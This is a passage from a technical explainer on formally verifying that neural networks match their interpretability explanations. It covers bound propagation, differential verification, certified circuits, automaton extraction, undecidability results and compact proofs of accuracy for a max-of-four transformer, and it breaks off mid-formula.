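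Better methods keep the bounds as formulas in the inputs. When z is between −62 and 62, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 62)/2. Substituting this line into the output formula lowers the output's upper bound from 123.504 to 92.752. We can also bound max(x, y) with linear functions, then subtract to bound its difference from the output. But even the best choice of linear functions allows a difference of up to 31, while the true maximum is 0.496.

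If the computed range stays within the tolerance, this proves the match. A range that exceeds the tolerance is inconclusive, because the excess may come from the approximation. Branch and bound then splits the problem and computes new ranges for each part, repeating until it proves the match on every part or finds a counterexample.

The number of cases a solver must check depends heavily on how it splits the domain. If it splits on the sign of x − y, two parts are enough, because the ReLU is linear in each. If it cuts the square of inputs into four smaller squares, it can settle the ones away from the diagonal immediately, since x − y has the same sign throughout each. It must keep cutting those on the diagonal until they are less than one unit wide, which takes six rounds and leaves 190 squares. For a ReLU network, splitting on the units always terminates because the number of cases is finite.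 The method is therefore sound and complete in exact arithmetic, though it may take too long to be practical.

### Following the difference between two networks

Bounding each network separately discards the fact that they resemble each other. Differential verification computes a range for their difference at every layer. If matching units in the two networks have values a and a′ and outgoing weights w and w′, then

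w · a − w′ · a′ = w · (a − a′) + (w − w′) · a′

The first term carries the existing difference forward, and the second adds the effect of the difference in weights. When the networks are similar, both terms are small. A ReLU never enlarges the difference, because the new difference lies between zero and the old one.

For the two-input network, we can write the explanation as y + ReLU(x − y). The ReLU units in the network and the explanation then have the same value, and the weights after them differ by 0.008. With x and y between 0 and 62, the outputs differ by at most 0.008 × 62 = 0.496. This proves the match without splitting into cases, whereas separate bounds allowed a gap of 31.

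Teuber and colleagues built a tool called VeryDiff on this idea. They compared networks with pruned copies, which had some weights or units removed, and tested VeryDiff against α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier.

| Task of the networks | What has to match | Proved by VeryDiff | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | outputs within a tolerance | 150 | 121 |
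| Handwritten digits | outputs within a tolerance | 352 | 175 |
| Particle physics | top answer, where the first network is confident | 77 | 18 |

On the collision-avoidance queries that both tools solved, VeryDiff was typically 15 times as fast as the other tool. For the digit networks, it found 62 counterexamples, while the other tool found 110.

The method suits explanations with the same layout as the network, such as a circuit or a copy with tidied weights. It would help less with the causal abstraction literature's three-unit formula for the maximum, because those units do not correspond to the network's.

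The method also doesn't help prove that two networks always give the same top answer, because near-ties can flip even between very similar networks. In fact, it slowed those proofs down. Teuber and colleagues therefore require the same top answer only where the first network is confident. They measure confidence with softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. If the top answer has a probability of at least δ, its score leads every other score by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)). At 90% confidence the lead is at least about 2.2, so the top answer cannot change if every score differs by less than about 1.1 between the networks.

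This claim is weaker because it leaves out every input on which the first network is less confident. For some of the particle-physics networks, VeryDiff could prove it only at a confidence threshold of 99.99999%, which excludes nearly all inputs of interest.

### Circuits certified around chosen images

Hadad and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to find circuits with a guarantee. Their joined model feeds the same image to the full network and to a copy in which every component outside the circuit is set to zero. The solver then checks whether the score for the correct class can differ between the two by more than a tolerance.

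To find a circuit, the researchers started from the full network and considered its components one at a time, from the last layer to the first, removing each one if the remaining circuit still passed a test. In the sampled version, the test was to run the circuit on three images, which for the classifiers came from the same class. In the certified version, α,β-CROWN had to prove that the circuit stays within the tolerance on every image in a small ball around each of the three, where a ball contains all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a set amount. They then checked the sampled circuits over the same balls.

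| Network | Components | Largest pixel change | Sampled circuit: size | Sampled circuit: holds over the balls | Certified circuit: size | Time, sampled | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 0.2 s | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 0.3 s | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 0.1 s | 991 s |
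| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 8 | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The certified circuits hold over the balls in 100% of cases and are only slightly larger. The percentages for sampled circuits exclude the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier timed out. They are also a harsh test of sampling, because the sampled version used only three images. Trying random images inside the balls, or searching there for counterexamples, might have exposed many of the failures with much less computation, though without a guarantee.

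An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and if brightness runs from 0 to 1, one of these balls that lets each pixel change by up to 0.01 fills at most about 10⁻¹³³² of the space of possible images. Each circuit's guarantee covers only three such balls, and another three images can produce a different circuit. The guarantees therefore don't show that one circuit matches the network on all images of a 7, let alone on all images.

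Larger balls make the circuits less useful as explanations. With a pixel change of 0.05, none of the sampled MNIST circuits held. The certified circuits kept an average of 28.8 of the 34 components, about 85% of the network, so they explain little about it.

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, explain why researchers use balls, which are small regions around known examples, as the domain. The natural domain would be the images that a network receives in use, but in most cases nobody can define that set precisely.

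The matching relation in these experiments is also loose. For MNIST, the score of the correct class may differ by up to 2 and the other scores don't count, so the circuit's top answer can differ from the network's. Hadad and colleagues also tried a relation in which the winning class had to stay ahead of the original runner-up by at least half its original lead, though a third class could still overtake both. Under this relation, sampled circuits held in 73% of cases and had 5.2 components on average, compared with 12.0 for certified circuits.

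### Certifying what happens outside the circuit

In a second experiment, Hadad and colleagues let the components outside the circuit take any combination of values that they can take on some image in the ball, instead of setting them to zero. The joined model now has two inputs. The full network processes a nearby image and passes its activations outside the circuit to the copy, which processes the original image. The verifier must prove that no nearby image pushes the circuit's output beyond the tolerance. This query covers the worst replacement from a continuous range, whereas causal scrubbing draws its replacement activations at random from a dataset.

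Circuits chosen with zero patching passed this test in 38% to 58% of cases, depending on the network, and those chosen with mean patching in 33% to 63%. The certified circuits always passed and were about as small, or smaller on MNIST. But the CIFAR-10 circuits kept about 65 of the 72 components with every method, so they were hardly simpler than the full network.

A search that removes components one at a time can also stop too early. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x for x between 0 and 1, with one unit for each term. Removing any single unit changes the output, so the search keeps all three. Removing both ReLU units together leaves the output unchanged at x.

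They prove that this cannot happen if adding components to a valid circuit always leaves it valid. This condition holds if the circuit must meet both guarantees at once, the patching domain includes the whole input domain, and activations from different inputs can be combined freely. They also calculate a lower limit on circuit size by finding small groups of components whose removal breaks the match. Any valid circuit must contain at least one component from each group. Some circuits in their experiments were exactly this size, so no smaller valid circuit exists for those images.

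### What current verifiers can handle

Verifiers have improved quickly, and the yearly competition between them has grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track by proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

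A verifier's ability to cover a whole domain depends heavily on the number of input variables. The ACAS Xu networks have five, and three tools settled all 186 queries about them with a limit of about two minutes per query. When researchers first posed these queries, some took days and others never finished. Another benchmark covers safety conditions for control systems over their entire range of states, each described by two to six numbers. Three tools settled all 12 of its queries. For image networks, the queries mostly concern small changes to particular images. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60 such queries on classifiers known to be hard to verify.

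One benchmark closely resembles checking an explanation. Its networks steer an aircraft along a taxiway, given the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that describe the surroundings. The explanation is a set of linear formulas, each for one region of the inputs, with a margin of error. The verifier has to prove that the network's output stays within that margin of the formula's value throughout each region. The older query format could not relate outputs to inputs, so the benchmark's designers added connections that carry the inputs through to the network's output. The new format reduces the need for such workarounds, and the verifier PyRAT now accepts queries that involve several networks.

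Transformers are harder because splitting into cases no longer makes everything linear. Eleftheriadis and colleagues point out that most SMT solvers cannot handle the exponentials in softmax. Attention also multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. Bound propagation can give these operations linear lower and upper bounds, and branch and bound can tighten them by splitting the ranges. Both α,β-CROWN and PyRAT support transformers in this way.

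But these solvers can handle only small networks. The competition's main transformer benchmark uses two image classifiers with two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights, compared with over 100 million in GPT-2. Its designers also replaced layer normalisation, which rescales activations by their spread on the current input, with batch normalisation, so a proof for one of these networks does not carry over to a standard transformer. Batch normalisation is much easier to verify because, after training, it multiplies and shifts each activation by fixed amounts, which makes it linear.

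The reliability of an "unsatisfiable" answer depends on the tool that gives it. SobolBox, one of the 2026 entrants, estimates output ranges by sampling and optimisation, and its developer describes its "unsatisfiable" answers as unsound. Rounding can also make a sound method give a wrong answer. The organisers want solvers to eventually produce a proof with every "unsatisfiable" result, so that others can check that result as easily as a counterexample.

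### Which explanations a solver can check

An explanation has to become constraints before a solver can compare it with anything. How difficult this is depends on the kind of explanation.

| Explanation | How to encode it |
|---|---|
| Maximum, absolute value, if-then rule | a few linear cases |
| Decision tree, or a linear formula for each region | one case for each leaf or region |
| Sorting a list of fixed length | comparisons between pairs of entries |
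| Circuit | a second copy of the network with the other components held constant |
| Formula with exponentials or cosines | ranges from bound propagation, since linear cases are not enough |
| Loop with no limit on its length | only up to a chosen number of steps |
| Label such as "romantic context" | impossible until someone turns it into a formula |

A solver can also check claims about internal values. For the two-input network, causal scrubbing could not distinguish the claim that the ReLU unit holds the excess of x over y from the claim that it holds the square of the excess. A solver can distinguish them when queried for an input on which the unit's activation differs from the claimed value. The query is unsatisfiable for the excess, but for the square it has the counterexample (2, 0), where the activation is 2 and the claimed value is 4.

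## Sequences and graphs of unlimited size

A network that reads text, DNA or maps can take inputs of any size, so there are infinitely many inputs and nobody can run the network on all of them. A single solver query has a fixed number of input variables, so a proof for strings of ten symbols doesn't cover strings of eleven, and checking each length separately would take infinitely many queries.

Induction can extend a proof about one step to sequences of any length. If the network and the explanation agree at the start, and every step preserves that agreement, they agree after any number of steps. This method suits recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step.

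The two-input network becomes recurrent if we feed its output back in as y. Let y start at 0, and let x be the next number in a sequence. Each step replaces y with y + 0.992 · ReLU(x − y), rounded to the nearest whole number. The explanation is now "the largest number so far".

### Searching through pairs of states

The product of two machines is a machine that runs both on the same input and records their states as a pair. To check whether the two always agree:

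1. Start with the pair of initial states.
2. Apply every possible input symbol to each new pair, and record the pairs that result.
3. If the two outputs differ in some pair, stop. The symbols that led there are a counterexample.
4. If no new pairs appear, the machines agree on every string of every length.

For sequences of whole numbers from 0 to 62, the search finds 63 pairs, from (0, 0) to (62, 62), and in each pair both machines hold the same number. The search has nothing left to explore after 63 × 63 = 3,969 steps, which proves that the machines match on sequences of any length.

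If the numbers go up to 63, reading 63 from (0, 0) leads to (62, 63), so the one-number sequence 63 is a counterexample. The full search finds 65 pairs, and only (62, 63) has a disagreement. A sequence reaches it only if its first number above zero is 63, and a second 63 corrects the error, because 62.992 rounds to 63. The network therefore gives 62 for the sequence 0, 63, 5 but 63 for 63, 63.

Without the rounding, and with real numbers from 0 to 63 as inputs, there are infinitely many pairs and the search never finishes. An *invariant* can replace it. This is a statement that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Let M be the true maximum so far. The invariant is that y is never negative and falls short of M by at most 0.504:

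- If x is at most y, nothing changes.
- If x is between y and M, then y moves towards x, so the shortfall shrinks.
- If x is above M, it becomes the new maximum, and the shortfall is 0.008 · (x − y). Since y is at least 0, this is at most 0.008 × 63 = 0.504.

The unrounded gap therefore stays below 0.51 on sequences of every length. The proof needs the condition that y is never negative. Without it, a shortfall of 0.504 would allow y to be −0.504, and the last case would then give 0.508. Finding such extra conditions is often the hardest part of a proof by induction.

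### When small errors build up

In the running maximum, errors do not accumulate. They do in a network for parity, which has to report whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Let the state h start at 0, let each symbol x replace h with

ReLU(h − x) + w · ReLU(x − h)

and let the network answer "odd" when h is above 0.5. The explanation is an automaton with two states, even and odd, that switches at every 1. If w is exactly 1, the search finds two pairs:

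| Pair | After reading 0 | After reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, even) | (0, even) | (1, odd) |
| (1, odd) | (1, odd) | (0, even) |

These four steps prove the match for every string. Suppose training had instead produced w = 0.99. The first 1 takes h to 0.99, the second to 0.0099 and the third to 0.980. With each further 1, the values for odd and even counts both move closer to 0.497. The network is right on every string with up to 526 1s. On the 527th 1, h is 0.49998 and the network wrongly answers "even", as it does for every larger odd count. It would still score 100% on any test with strings of up to 500 symbols. The search through pairs finds the failure at its 528th pair. Rounding h after every step would remove the drift and bring the number of pairs back to two.

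### Three networks certified at every size

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used arguments of this kind for three of the networks that a language model wrote for them. The first finds genes. It reads DNA in groups of three letters, called codons, starting from the first letter, and labels each codon with its amino acid if it lies inside a gene. The check has three parts:

1. Run the first layer on all 64 codons, to confirm that it identifies each one.
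2. Start the recurrent part in its initial state and apply all 64 codons to every state that turns up. The search finds three states, so it covers 3 × 64 = 192 steps.
3. Check the output for every combination of state and codon.

All three parts passed in under a second, which proves that the network is exact on DNA of every length. Its three states encode only two conditions, inside and outside a gene. Two of the states therefore have the same meaning, but the search doesn't require this information in advance.

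The second network gives the distance from each cell of a maze to the goal. It marks the goal as reached, then at each step marks every free cell next to a reached one. A cell's distance is the number of steps it spends unmarked. Since the same rule applies everywhere, the check only has to cover one cell and its four neighbours. A wall is never marked, so it has 16 possible neighbourhoods. An ordinary free cell and the goal have 32 each, because each can be marked or unmarked. The network follows the rule in all 80 cases, and induction over the steps extends this to every grid. The network must run for at least as many steps as the longest distance, and float32 limits it to about 1.39 million steps.

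The same technique certified two networks for the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to its eight neighbours. Checking 512 neighbourhoods covers boards of every size.

The third network computes shortest paths from a source through a graph whose edges have whole-number lengths from 1 to 5. For each node it stores a closeness, which is meant to be 4,096 minus the distance. The source starts at 4,096 and every other node at 0. In each round, a node subtracts the edge length from each neighbour's closeness and takes the largest result, m. It then updates its own closeness c to

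ReLU(c) + ReLU(m − c)

This should equal the larger of c and m. Bhattacharjee and colleagues confirmed that it does for all 17 million possible pairs of whole numbers. By induction, after t rounds each node's closeness is 4,096 minus the length of the shortest path with at most t edges, or 0 if that is negative. After enough rounds, the network outputs the smaller of the true distance and 4,096.

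The network is therefore correct for distances up to 4,096 and wrong from 4,097 onward, although it had passed every test on graphs of up to 200 nodes. On a chain of edges of length 5, the proof implies that the first error occurs at the 820th node, whose distance is 4,100. The researchers correctly predicted both failure points before running the network. The explanation that matches the network on every graph is "the distance from the source, or 4,096 if that is smaller", not simply "the distance from the source". A user can treat an output of 4,096 as a warning that the true distance may be larger.

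All three networks have only whole-number weights, which helps keep the number of states or cases low. Trained weights would tend to behave like the 0.99 in the parity network.

### Learning an automaton from a trained network

For trained recurrent networks, researchers have mostly tried to extract a finite automaton and then test it. Many use L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm, which learns an automaton through membership and equivalence queries. A membership query checks whether a given string belongs to the target set. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is right and returns a counterexample if it isn't. L* assumes that two prefixes lead to the same state until it finds an ending that, when added to both, produces one string in the set and one outside it. Each counterexample supplies such an ending.

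Running the network answers a membership query. An equivalence query is much harder, because it asks whether an explanation matches the network on every string. The usual substitute is to sample. At the i-th equivalence query, draw at least

nᵢ = (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2) / ε

random strings, and accept the automaton if it matches the network on all of them. An automaton that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of strings passes with probability at most (1 − ε)^nᵢ, which is below δ/2ⁱ. Over all the queries, these probabilities add up to at most δ. With ε = 0.1% and δ = 5%, the first query takes 3,689 strings and the tenth takes 9,928. The final automaton then matches at least 99.9% of strings, with 95% confidence.

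"99.9% of strings" refers to the distribution the tester chose. Nobody can draw uniformly from infinitely many strings, so every sampler must favour some lengths. If a sampler ends the string with probability 1/10 after each symbol, fewer than one string in 10²⁴ will have the 527 symbols needed to expose the parity network with w = 0.99.

In 2018, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav presented a more directed method in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. The method divides the network's possible hidden states into regions and treats each region as one state of a second automaton. When this automaton and the one from L* disagree on a string, running the network on that string shows which is wrong. If L*'s automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample. If the second automaton is wrong, a region contains states that behave differently, and the method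 splits that region. The procedure stops when the two automata agree.

Every counterexample from this method is genuine, but agreement between the automata does not prove that either one matches the network. The method infers the behaviour of a whole region from a single hidden state in it, and other states in the region may behave differently. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav point out this gap, and in one of their experiments the method accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

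The method was far better than random sampling at finding errors. Two networks learned to recognise balanced brackets among letters, and both scored 100% on about 44,600 training strings. No finite automaton can handle unlimited nesting, so each proposed automaton was correct only up to some depth, and each counterexample extended that depth by one level. Within 400 seconds, the method reached a depth of eight for both networks, while random sampling reached two for one and three for the other. One counterexample was an unbalanced string that the network accepted, an error that sampling never found. For the network that accepted 25.net as an email address, the method had built a 134-state automaton after three minutes, but this automaton was hardly better than chance on the training strings, and the procedure never finished.

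Later work studied networks that assign a probability to each string. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) describes two such extensions. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav returned to sampling, with a probabilistic guarantee for a looser kind of equivalence. Okudono and colleagues used regression to answer the equivalence query, without a guarantee.

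### Programs that count

Each position in a transformer can draw on all earlier positions, so the stored information grows with the string instead of staying a fixed size, and the search through pairs does not apply directly. Researchers therefore often study programs in C-RASP, a variant of RASP built around counting. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) supports this choice by showing that idealised transformers can express every C-RASP program and, under an idealised form of training, will learn to run it correctly on strings longer than those they trained on. Parity without position information is outside C-RASP, and transformers have long had trouble learning it.

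A C-RASP program for balanced brackets counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position. It records a violation wherever closing brackets outnumber opening ones. It accepts the string if there are no violations and the two counts are equal at the end. It rejects "][" because the first position is a violation, even though the final counts are equal.

*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) translates such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control software. Each count becomes a state variable that increases by 1 or stays the same at each step. To compare two programs, the researchers give both the same input and try to prove that whenever a string ends, both accept it or both reject it. They use Kind 2, a tool that looks for a proof by induction using SMT solvers. If the property fails, Kind 2 returns a string on which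 the programs differ. For example, if someone simplified the bracket program by dropping the test for violations, the string "][" would show that the two versions are not equivalent.

In their main experiment, Jiang and colleagues searched for a smaller program equivalent to a reference program. A random local search proposed candidates that fitted all the examples so far. Kind 2 checked each candidate, and any counterexamples it found were added to the examples. For 15 of 18 sets of strings, this loop ended with a program that Kind 2 proved equivalent to the reference on every string, after 4 to 27 rounds and a total of 10 to 91 seconds of checking. For the other three, Kind 2 did not prove any candidate equivalent within the five-minute limit.

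If the reference program contains a mistake, any program proved equivalent to it makes the same mistake. For example, the program that Jiang and colleagues print for "contains at least one a" tests for a b instead, so every equivalent program does too.

These proofs compare one program with another, and none involves a trained transformer. According to Jiang and colleagues, current translations into C-RASP start from a special class of idealised transformers, so they don't apply to ordinarily trained networks. Huang and colleagues start from trained transformers, but they use interventions to prune the resulting program and test the match on random strings. A researcher could extract a program, simplify it and have Kind 2 prove that the simplification is exact, but the evidence that the transformer computes the program would still come from tests on sampled inputs.

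### What undecidability rules out

Some of these gaps can never close completely because the underlying problems are undecidable, which means that no procedure always finishes with the right answer. The classic example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given computer program ever stops. Marzouk and de la Higuera proved that comparing a ReLU recurrent network with a probabilistic automaton is at least as hard as the halting problem, and therefore also undecidable.

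The proof uses an earlier result that a recurrent network with exact arithmetic can simulate any computer program, using the digits of a hidden unit as memory. It constructs a network that reads strings of a single repeated letter and simulates one step of the program per letter. While the program runs, the network assigns the same probabilities as a one-state automaton: 1/2 to the empty string, 1/4 to one letter, 1/8 to two, and so on. When the program stops, one hidden unit switches to 1 and the probabilities change. The network and the automaton are therefore equivalent exactly when the program never stops, so a procedure that could always determine whether they are equivalent would also solve the halting problem.

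Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved a similar result for C-RASP. Their proof starts from systems of equations in whole numbers, such as x · y = z. No procedure can decide for every such system whether it has a solution. A C-RASP program can check a proposed solution written as a string, with each number given by how often a letter occurs. The program accepts some string exactly when the equations have a solution, so no procedure can decide for every C-RASP program whether it is equivalent to one that rejects everything. It follows that no procedure can calculate, from the size of two C-RASP programs, a length N such that agreement on all strings up to N proves agreement on all strings, even for programs with only two levels of counting.

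The shortcut does exist for a weaker class of programs, which can compare counts with fixed numbers but not with each other. These correspond to transformers that round to a fixed precision everywhere, including inside attention. N grows exponentially with the size of the program, and in the worst case it has to. For example, a very short program can accept only the string of exactly one million a's, and checking shorter strings would not distinguish it from a program that rejects everything. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* that it is enough to check strings with a short description, such as "a, one million times". This reduces the number of strings to check from doubly exponential to exponential in the size of the program. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) derives further bounds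 for fixed-precision transformers and describes full C-RASP as too broad a class for such bounds.

A particular match can still be proved even though the general problem is undecidable, as the gene finder shows. If the network and the explanation disagree on some string, testing them on all strings in order of length will eventually find it. If they match on every string, that search never ends, and no method is guaranteed to find a proof. Kind 2 can therefore be sound for C-RASP but not complete, and some of its runs will end without an answer.

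A weaker claim can also be decidable. If the domain includes only strings up to a given length, checking every string decides the claim, although Marzouk and de la Higuera show that no method can be fast in every case. They also give a procedure that decides whether a recurrent network and an automaton assign any string probabilities that differ by more than a tolerance c. It goes through the strings until each model has less than c of its probability left, after which no remaining string can differ by more than c. This requires each model's probabilities to add up to 1. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) proves that it is undecidable whether a ReLU recurrent network meets this condition.

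The proof about recurrent networks also depends on exact arithmetic with unlimited digits, which no computer has. A recurrent network with 100 hidden units of 32 bits each has at most 2³²⁰⁰ states, so a search through pairs of its states and a finite automaton's states must end. But 2³²⁰⁰ has 964 digits, so the search is practical only if the network reaches a tiny fraction of those states.

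## Proofs that use the explanation to cover many inputs at once

If an explanation correctly identifies inputs that a network treats alike, one calculation can cover them all. The Luhn check used this to cover 10¹⁶ card numbers with 145 states. Trained networks match their explanations only approximately, so a proof about a trained network must also bound the effect of the deviations. Researchers call the proof compact if it takes much less computation than running the network on every input.

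### Margin against distance

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, set out four steps for a network that scores several possible answers:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised model, a copy of the network altered so that it follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input, find a lower limit on the idealised model's margin, which is how far the right answer's score leads the next one.
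3. For each input, find an upper limit on the distance between the idealised model and the real network.
4. Count the inputs on which the margin exceeds the distance. The network is right on all of them.

Write f for the network's scores, h for the idealised model's, c for the right answer and z for a wrong one. Then

f(c) − f(z) = [h(c) − h(z)] − [(h(c) − f(c)) + (f(z) − h(z))]

The first bracket is the idealised lead. The second is how much the right answer loses in the real network plus how much the wrong answer gains, and this total is at most the distance in step 3. If the idealised lead is larger than that distance, the real network also prefers c.

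These proofs save computation by using limits that hold for a whole group of inputs. Working out both limits separately for every input would save nothing over running the network.

In the two-input network, the idealised model has a weight of 1 instead of 0.992, so it computes the maximum exactly. Its output is a whole number, and the rounded answer changes only if the output moves by at least 0.5, so the margin is 0.5 on every pair. The distance between the two models' outputs is 0.008 times the amount by which x exceeds y. The number of pairs the proof certifies depends on how it groups them.

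| Groups | Checks | Limit on the distance | Pairs certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| all pairs together | 1 | 0.504 | 0 |
| x at most y, x above y | 2 | 0 and 0.504 | 2,080 |
| one group for each excess | 64 | from 0 to 0.504 | 4,095 |

With a single group, the distance limit is just above the margin, so the proof only guarantees an accuracy of at least 0%. With 64 groups, only (63, 0) fails. Someone who knew where to divide the pairs would need only two checks, because a limit of 0.008 × 62 = 0.496 covers every excess up to 62.

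The network may still be correct on an uncertified input. The single group leaves all 4,096 pairs uncertified, although the network is right on all but one of them. Someone still has to run the network on (63, 0) to learn that it fails there.

### A transformer that finds the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced compact proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a transformer with one layer, one attention head and 8,320 weights to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million. They chose four numbers because running the network on every input would not be feasible for longer sequences. They trained networks from 151 random starting points, and these averaged 99.92% accuracy.

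According to their explanation, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. In the sequence 40, 38, 37, 35, the 40 gets about 90% of the attention, but in 40, 39, 39, 39 it gets only 53%. Copying becomes unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters little because only one sequence in 7,000 contains nothing larger.

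The explanation leaves out the small effects of the order of the numbers and of a path that carries the last number to the output without passing through the attention head. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of order on attention, average accuracy barely changed, from 99.92% to 99.93%.

Each of their theorems gives a lower bound on one network's accuracy over all sequences. The first part of the proof is a general argument that a certain calculation never returns more than the true accuracy, whatever the network's weights. The second part is a record of that calculation on the particular network, which gives the bound and serves as the certificate. The record is far longer than the argument, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

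### Why three different numbers are enough

Most sequences contain four different numbers, yet it is enough to check sequences with at most three: the largest, the last and one other. Take 20, 50, 10, 30. The largest number is 50, the last is 30, and 20 and 10 fill the remaining places. Pick any wrong answer and ignore the order of the numbers for now. The network scores 50 above that wrong answer exactly when

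F + g(20) + g(10) > 0

Here F collects the effects of 50 and 30, and g(t) is the effect of putting t in one of the remaining places. (Attention shares must add up to 1, which ties the places together. Multiplying the lead by the total attention before normalisation removes the tie and doesn't change the sign.)

This sum is the average of F + 2g(20) and F + 2g(10), the sums for the sequences 20, 50, 20, 30 and 10, 50, 10, 30. If the network prefers 50 in both of those sequences, both sums are positive, so their average is positive and the network must prefer 50 in the original sequence too. Order has a small effect, so Gross and colleagues assume the least favourable arrangement in every case.

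There are fewer than 64³ = 262,144 ways to choose the largest, the last and the other number. The resulting "cubic" proof guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3% with about 2²⁵ operations. Running every sequence takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, roughly four million times as many, and would raise the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

### Assuming the worst about everything unexplained

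Shorter proofs can't go through all those triples, so they have to simplify the network further. They assume that whatever the explanation leaves out takes the values that would lower the network's performance most, which gives a worst-case guarantee. Causal scrubbing instead fills those gaps with activations from random inputs, so it measures an average.

An exact calculation of the direct path's effect would pair every possible last number with every possible largest number. The shorter proof instead uses, for each answer, the largest boost that any last number could give it, and assumes that boost for every input. When the third number is well below the largest, the proof also assumes the worst case for what the head copies from it. The head pays little attention to such a number, so this assumption weakens the bound only slightly.

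The network's attention scores form a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head might attend to. One pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern. A proof can keep this pattern and bound the rest.

Treating parts separately ignores the fact that they share inputs. Gross and colleagues recover some of this information with what they call the "mean+diff trick". Suppose one part contributes 0 when y = 0 and 10 when y = 1, while another contributes 10 when y = 0 and 0 when y = 1, give or take 1. The total is never below 9, but adding the separate minimums gives 0 + (−1) = −1, because the two minimums occur at different values of y. The trick moves the second part's average for each y into the first part. The first part is then 10 for both values of y, the second varies only between −1 and 1,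 and the minimums add up to 9.

Combining such shortcuts in different ways gave 100 strategies, or 102 counting the cubic proof and brute force. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without the mean+diff trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
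| Simplified attention table | 2²² (4 million) | 67.5% |
| Simplified attention table, cruder error limit | 2²² | 28.4% |
| Simplified direct path | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| Simplified direct path, cruder error limit | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The last figure amounts to about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences.

Gross and colleagues also counted how many free values each proof leaves unexplained. Brute force leaves about 2³⁰, one score for each of 64 answers on each sequence. The cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴, and the shorter ones leave 2¹² or 2¹³. Shorter proofs seem to need more understanding. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks whose attention table was closer to the single pattern, though this closeness accounted for only 41% of the variation even for the strategy with the clearest trend. Gross and colleagues could not shorten the copying step, and they suspect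 this is because they don't fully understand how the weights carry it out.

### How small errors compound

The attention table is a product of several weight matrices. Replacing the finished table with its main pattern causes little error. Gross and colleagues also tried simplifying each matrix before multiplying, which would have shortened the proof further. Each simplification was accurate by itself, but they had to assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude above the true error, which made the accuracy bound vacuous.

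For example, suppose a proof must show that 10,000 errors, each 0.001 in size, add up to less than a margin of 1. If their signs are unrelated, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.1, but if they all have the same sign, the total is 10. A proof that doesn't account for the signs must allow for 10, so it certifies nothing, even though the real error is almost certainly far below the margin. The worst case also grows with depth. If each layer can at most double an error, ten layers can multiply it by 1,024. Bound propagation has the same problem.

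Multiplying out the matrices would give the true error, but the proof was meant to avoid that computation. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there is no short, human-readable reason why a network's noise stays small. If so, better proof techniques will not be enough in those cases, because there is no short explanation for them to use.

### Two rival explanations of one network

Wu and colleagues studied a task that already had two conflicting published explanations. The network takes two permutations of five objects, x and y, and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible pairs. Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that such networks represent permutations as matrices and multiply them. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that each hidden unit responds identically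 to every permutation in a block called a coset, such as all those that send a given object to a given place.

The explanation that Wu and colleagues propose starts from a small set of points, in the simplest case five evenly spaced ones. A permutation of the objects rearranges these points. Each hidden unit deals with one ordered pair of them, so a complete circuit for five points needs at least 25 units. If the units fit together properly, the score of a candidate answer z has the form

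score(z) = s(x⁻¹ z y⁻¹)

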